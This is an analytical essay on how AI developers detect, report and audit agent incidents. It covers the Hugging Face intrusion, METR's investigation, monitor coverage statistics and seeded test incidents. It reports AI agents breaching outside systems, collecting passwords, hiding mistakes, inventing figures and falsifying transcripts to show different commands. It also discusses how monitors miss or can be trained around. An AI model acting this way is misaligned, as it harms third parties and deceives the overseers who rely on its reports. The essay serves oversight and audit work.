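The Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI has therefore set no deadline for the cases most likely to involve other people's systems. The missing deadline matters because the company took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A short first notice would suit these cases better than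 a report with no deadline.

OpenAI's criteria for publishing examples of misalignment leave a lot to judgement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes the company as saying that such examples can reveal weak safeguards, challenge assumptions about models, or help other developers identify problems they may soon face. Two reasonable employees could disagree about whether a case does any of these things. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

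The framework is still better than OpenAI's earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or include them in a system card. OpenAI now intends to publish even when it has not fixed the behaviour, but its own staff still decide what to publish.

The reports allow a rough check on delays. The table gives dates for four of the six cases, combining several news accounts.

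| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model adds unrelated instructions to its summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tells itself to hide mistakes | About six weeks before discovery | 9 July | 69 |
| Model uses an exposed access key, then invents earnings figures | 15 May | 25 May | 114 |
| Model uploads a file so that it can cite it as a source | Apparently October 2025 | 25 May | 114 |

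All four took far longer to publish than the new targets would allow. The time to discovery ranged from ten days to about seven months. At least three of the six cases were discovered on 25 May, which suggests that one search found several of them. If so, the number of known incidents depends on how often the company searches, and it may find none in a given month only because it didn't search.

### Incidents that developers' own searches missed

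The GPT-5.6 Sol case is the one Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, in which a monitor covering 20% of samples took six weeks to catch the behaviour. The delay probably had a cause other than the 80% of samples that the monitor did not read. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this kind of instruction in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during the model's training. At that rate, a monitor that recognised the behaviour would have a 95% chance of catching it within 138 summaries. If the monitor read a random fifth of the summaries, the model would have had to write only about 690 for the monitor to have the same chance.

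A large training run almost certainly produces far more than 690 summaries in six weeks. Either the behaviour was much rarer at first, the monitor did not yet recognise it, or nobody acted on what it flagged. Reading more summaries would help only in the first case. Partial coverage matters most for incidents that happen only once, because a monitor that reads a fifth of all runs has an 80% chance of missing each one.

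OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the intrusion, the company monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the relevant evaluations. It says the company's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim probably overstates how well the monitor would catch a new kind of incident, because the monitor was tested on the same incident whose investigation OpenAI had used to improve its monitoring of these particular behaviours. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

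People also lost information after noticing the message board. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. When staff rebuilt the affected software, they unintentionally deleted the agents' messages.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. It missed a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise when it accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error stopped it. The model then broke into someone else's machine, gained administrator access and kept collecting passwords until it used up its computing budget.

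Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed an incident before any outsider had read a transcript.

If there were only four incidents, the first search found 75% of them. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The 75% is a maximum, since any incident that Anthropic has not found would lower it.

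### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a developer's records so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning.

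The investigators got all of this in stages. OpenAI had planned a single visit, from 29 to 31 July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 August and gave them a broader set of transcripts. A small fraction of the relevant messages and activity was still missing.

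METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming and attributes the gaps in the data to the scale and complexity of the incident, so the gaps are not evidence of concealment. But if the investigators had stopped after the first visit, they would have drawn conclusions from data without fully understanding its gaps. They could get more data only because OpenAI agreed.

Investigators also cannot tell from the data how common misbehaviour was. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but METR analysed only those that had used the message board, so it would have missed an agent that cheated but never used the board. To estimate a rate, the investigators would have needed a random sample of all the agents.

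OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR stated that OpenAI had not, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This compromise is useful because readers learn whether the redactions affected the findings without seeing what was removed.

The investigators' dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to correct for. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator who needs another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism, and a legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

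Developers have since promised more regular access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them whether or not its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Mills adds that Anthropic has commissioned a safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

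An embedded evaluator could ask for missing data without waiting for another visit. How much this improves on METR's investigation will depend on whether evaluators can choose which runs to read and can publish findings the company dislikes.

### Sampling 1 million agent runs

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many incidents occurred in 1 million agent runs. The developer's monitor has flagged 10,000 of those runs. The auditor takes one random sample from the flagged runs and another from the rest, as in other records audits.

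| | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Runs reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Incidents found | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated total incidents | 500 | 0 |
| Range compatible with the sample | About 370 to 650 | 0 to about 990 |

About 5% of the sampled flagged runs contained an incident, which implies about 500 incidents in all 10,000 flagged runs. The unflagged sample contained none, but finding none rules out only rates above about 0.1% (3 / 3,000). At that rate, the 990,000 unflagged runs would contain about 990 incidents. The monitor may therefore have caught anywhere from about a third of the incidents (500 / 1,490) to all of them.

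If the auditor found one incident in the sample of unflagged runs, the estimate for all unflagged runs would rise from zero to 330, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 1,840. The auditor should therefore report the range and not describe a sample with no incidents as evidence that the monitor misses nothing.

To reduce the upper limit from 990 to 100, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 unflagged runs and find no incidents. At half an hour per run, one person would need about eight years, compared with just over a year for the original 4,000. AI reviewers would be faster, but METR found that the ones it used were often unreliable, and accounting for any incidents they missed would raise both the estimate and the upper limit.

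Auditors can save time by reading more of the runs that look suspicious, such as those the monitor scored just below its threshold. In ordinary conversations, users' reactions are another clue. OpenAI uses AI models to find past conversations in which a user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have been the reason. It found problems roughly twice as often in these conversations. That would only halve the reading needed to find an incident, and the method does not work in training runs without a user. Auditors should still draw some of the sample at random from all unflagged runs.

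The auditor also has to decide whether to count something like the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as about 700 bad runs. If the monitor had missed all 700, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88% chance of including at least one. For an incident confined to a single run, the chance would have been only 0.3%. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch an incident that involves many runs, but it will usually miss a rare, serious act by a single agent.

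### Planting test incidents

A seeded test incident is a known incident that an auditor plants to see whether the developer's process finds it. It measures recall, the share of incidents that the process catches. A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect examples of misbehaviour, preferably from several developers and including some that the monitoring team has never seen.
2. Insert them among ordinary transcripts, or recreate them in a sealed test environment, without telling the people who run the monitor.
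3. Record which ones the monitor flags, and when.
4. Follow the flagged ones to see which of them staff recognise, escalate and prepare to report.
5. Tell the staff, and remove the planted cases from the incident count.

Suppose the auditor plants 50 incidents and the monitor flags 40. The monitor's estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. In the previous example, the monitor flagged an estimated 500 real incidents. Dividing 500 by 0.8 gives a total of 625, so it missed about 125. The two ends of the recall interval give a range of about 60 to 250 missed incidents, much narrower than the 0 to 990 from random sampling. The 500 is also uncertain, so the true range is somewhat wider.

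This works only if the planted incidents are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of familiar kinds of incident but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, and half of all real incidents are unfamiliar. Its true recall is then 50%, so it caught 500 of 1,000 incidents and missed the other 500. The random sample of 3,000 unflagged runs might not reveal the lower recall, because it has a 22% chance of containing none of the missed incidents.

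Developers may overestimate how well their monitors work if they plant only incidents they already understand. A better test would use transcripts from another company's recent incidents, before the monitoring team has learned from them. The test should also cover every place where the developer stores transcripts. If an auditor had planted cases only in the transcripts that Anthropic searched, she would not have discovered that the search had left out a whole set.

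The fourth step matters because a flagged incident may still go unreported. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted incidents, staff recognise 32 of those, and 20 of the 32 reach the person who files reports, only 40% get through the whole process. An auditor who tested only the monitor would measure a detection rate of 80%.

A planted incident can also test whether a company can stop a run. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A planted incident might have revealed the fault earlier.

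Seeded tests are especially useful for comparing two models. OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes in 0.27% of monitored summaries from the training of GPT-6 Astra, one eighth of the share for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may simply be more honest. OpenAI also reports that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

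But fewer flags could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its misbehavior. METR warned that it might become more worried if the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved much less visibly (The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*). If the monitor catches 80% of Sol's concealed instructions, catching only 10% of Astra's would explain the whole eightfold difference. If it catches 40% of Astra's, the true rates would be about 2.7% for Sol and 0.7% for Astra, a fourfold improvement. Planting the same kinds of concealed instruction in both models' transcripts would help check this, as long as the planted examples imitate how each model writes.

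### What an auditor would need

No single record is enough to establish how many incidents occurred. The auditor needs several that can be compared with each other.

| Record | What it would help the auditor check |
|---|---|
| List of all runs from the billing or scheduling system | Whether any transcripts are missing |
| Complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning | Whether a run contained an incident |
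| Network and command logs that agents cannot edit | Whether the transcript is accurate |
| The monitor's scores, settings and outages | Which runs it covered and how strict it was |
| Dated alerts, internal messages and incident files | Who knew what, and when |

The scheduling system's records show the true exposure, which is the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred. If they list 1 million runs and the archive holds 940,000 transcripts, nobody can audit the other 60,000 runs until someone finds the missing transcripts. Sampling from the archive would not reveal the gap.

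The third is necessary because agents sometimes falsify their transcripts. None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence. But in the Hugging Face case, agents developed a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The auditor therefore needs to compare transcripts with logs from outside the agent's reach.

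Access to records is of limited use if the auditor can't choose which ones to see. She should be able to draw her own random sample, widen the period under review, interview staff in private and order the company to preserve data. METR had to accept the limits OpenAI set, but a regulator checking whether anyone withheld a report would also need to see the earlier training incidents and the company's own response.

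The auditor also needs people who can read code, understand how developers train models and recognise a security breach. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits on the investigation, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 4,000 runs would cost $1.2 million and reviewing 30,000 would cost $9 million. Ordinary runs should cost less to review, because the transcripts from the attack were extremely long and the $400,000 also paid for experiments. Even so, a state agency would probably need to hire specialist auditors or charge developers for the work.

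### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons not to hand over everything, one being that transcripts can reveal trade secrets. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts but allowed only 30 direct excerpts of reasoning in the public report, while METR's private version contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of transcript length. These limits are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, because most readers need the findings and the number of incidents more than the raw text.

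Security is a stronger objection, because transcripts from the Hugging Face attack describe working methods for breaking into real systems, and every additional copy or reader increases the chance of a leak. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, and by asking the developer to cancel exposed passwords first. But working there makes them depend on the developer's computers and search tools, so the list of runs and the logs that agents cannot edit should be copied to storage the auditor controls. These records contain much less dangerous detail than the transcripts.

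Checking customers' conversations raises a privacy problem. OpenAI's search for worsening moods covers only conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data, and an auditor bound by the same limit could say little about other users. It would be simplest to begin with training and internal testing, where many of the incidents of 2026 occurred and there are usually no customers to protect.

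Developers might respond to audits by making incidents less visible. Staff could write less down, as happens at some companies that fear lawsuits. Developers could also train models not to express bad intentions in their reasoning, which would lower the number of flags without necessarily improving behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer has trained the model against its own monitor, and check both what the agents wrote and the logs of what they did in a sample of runs.
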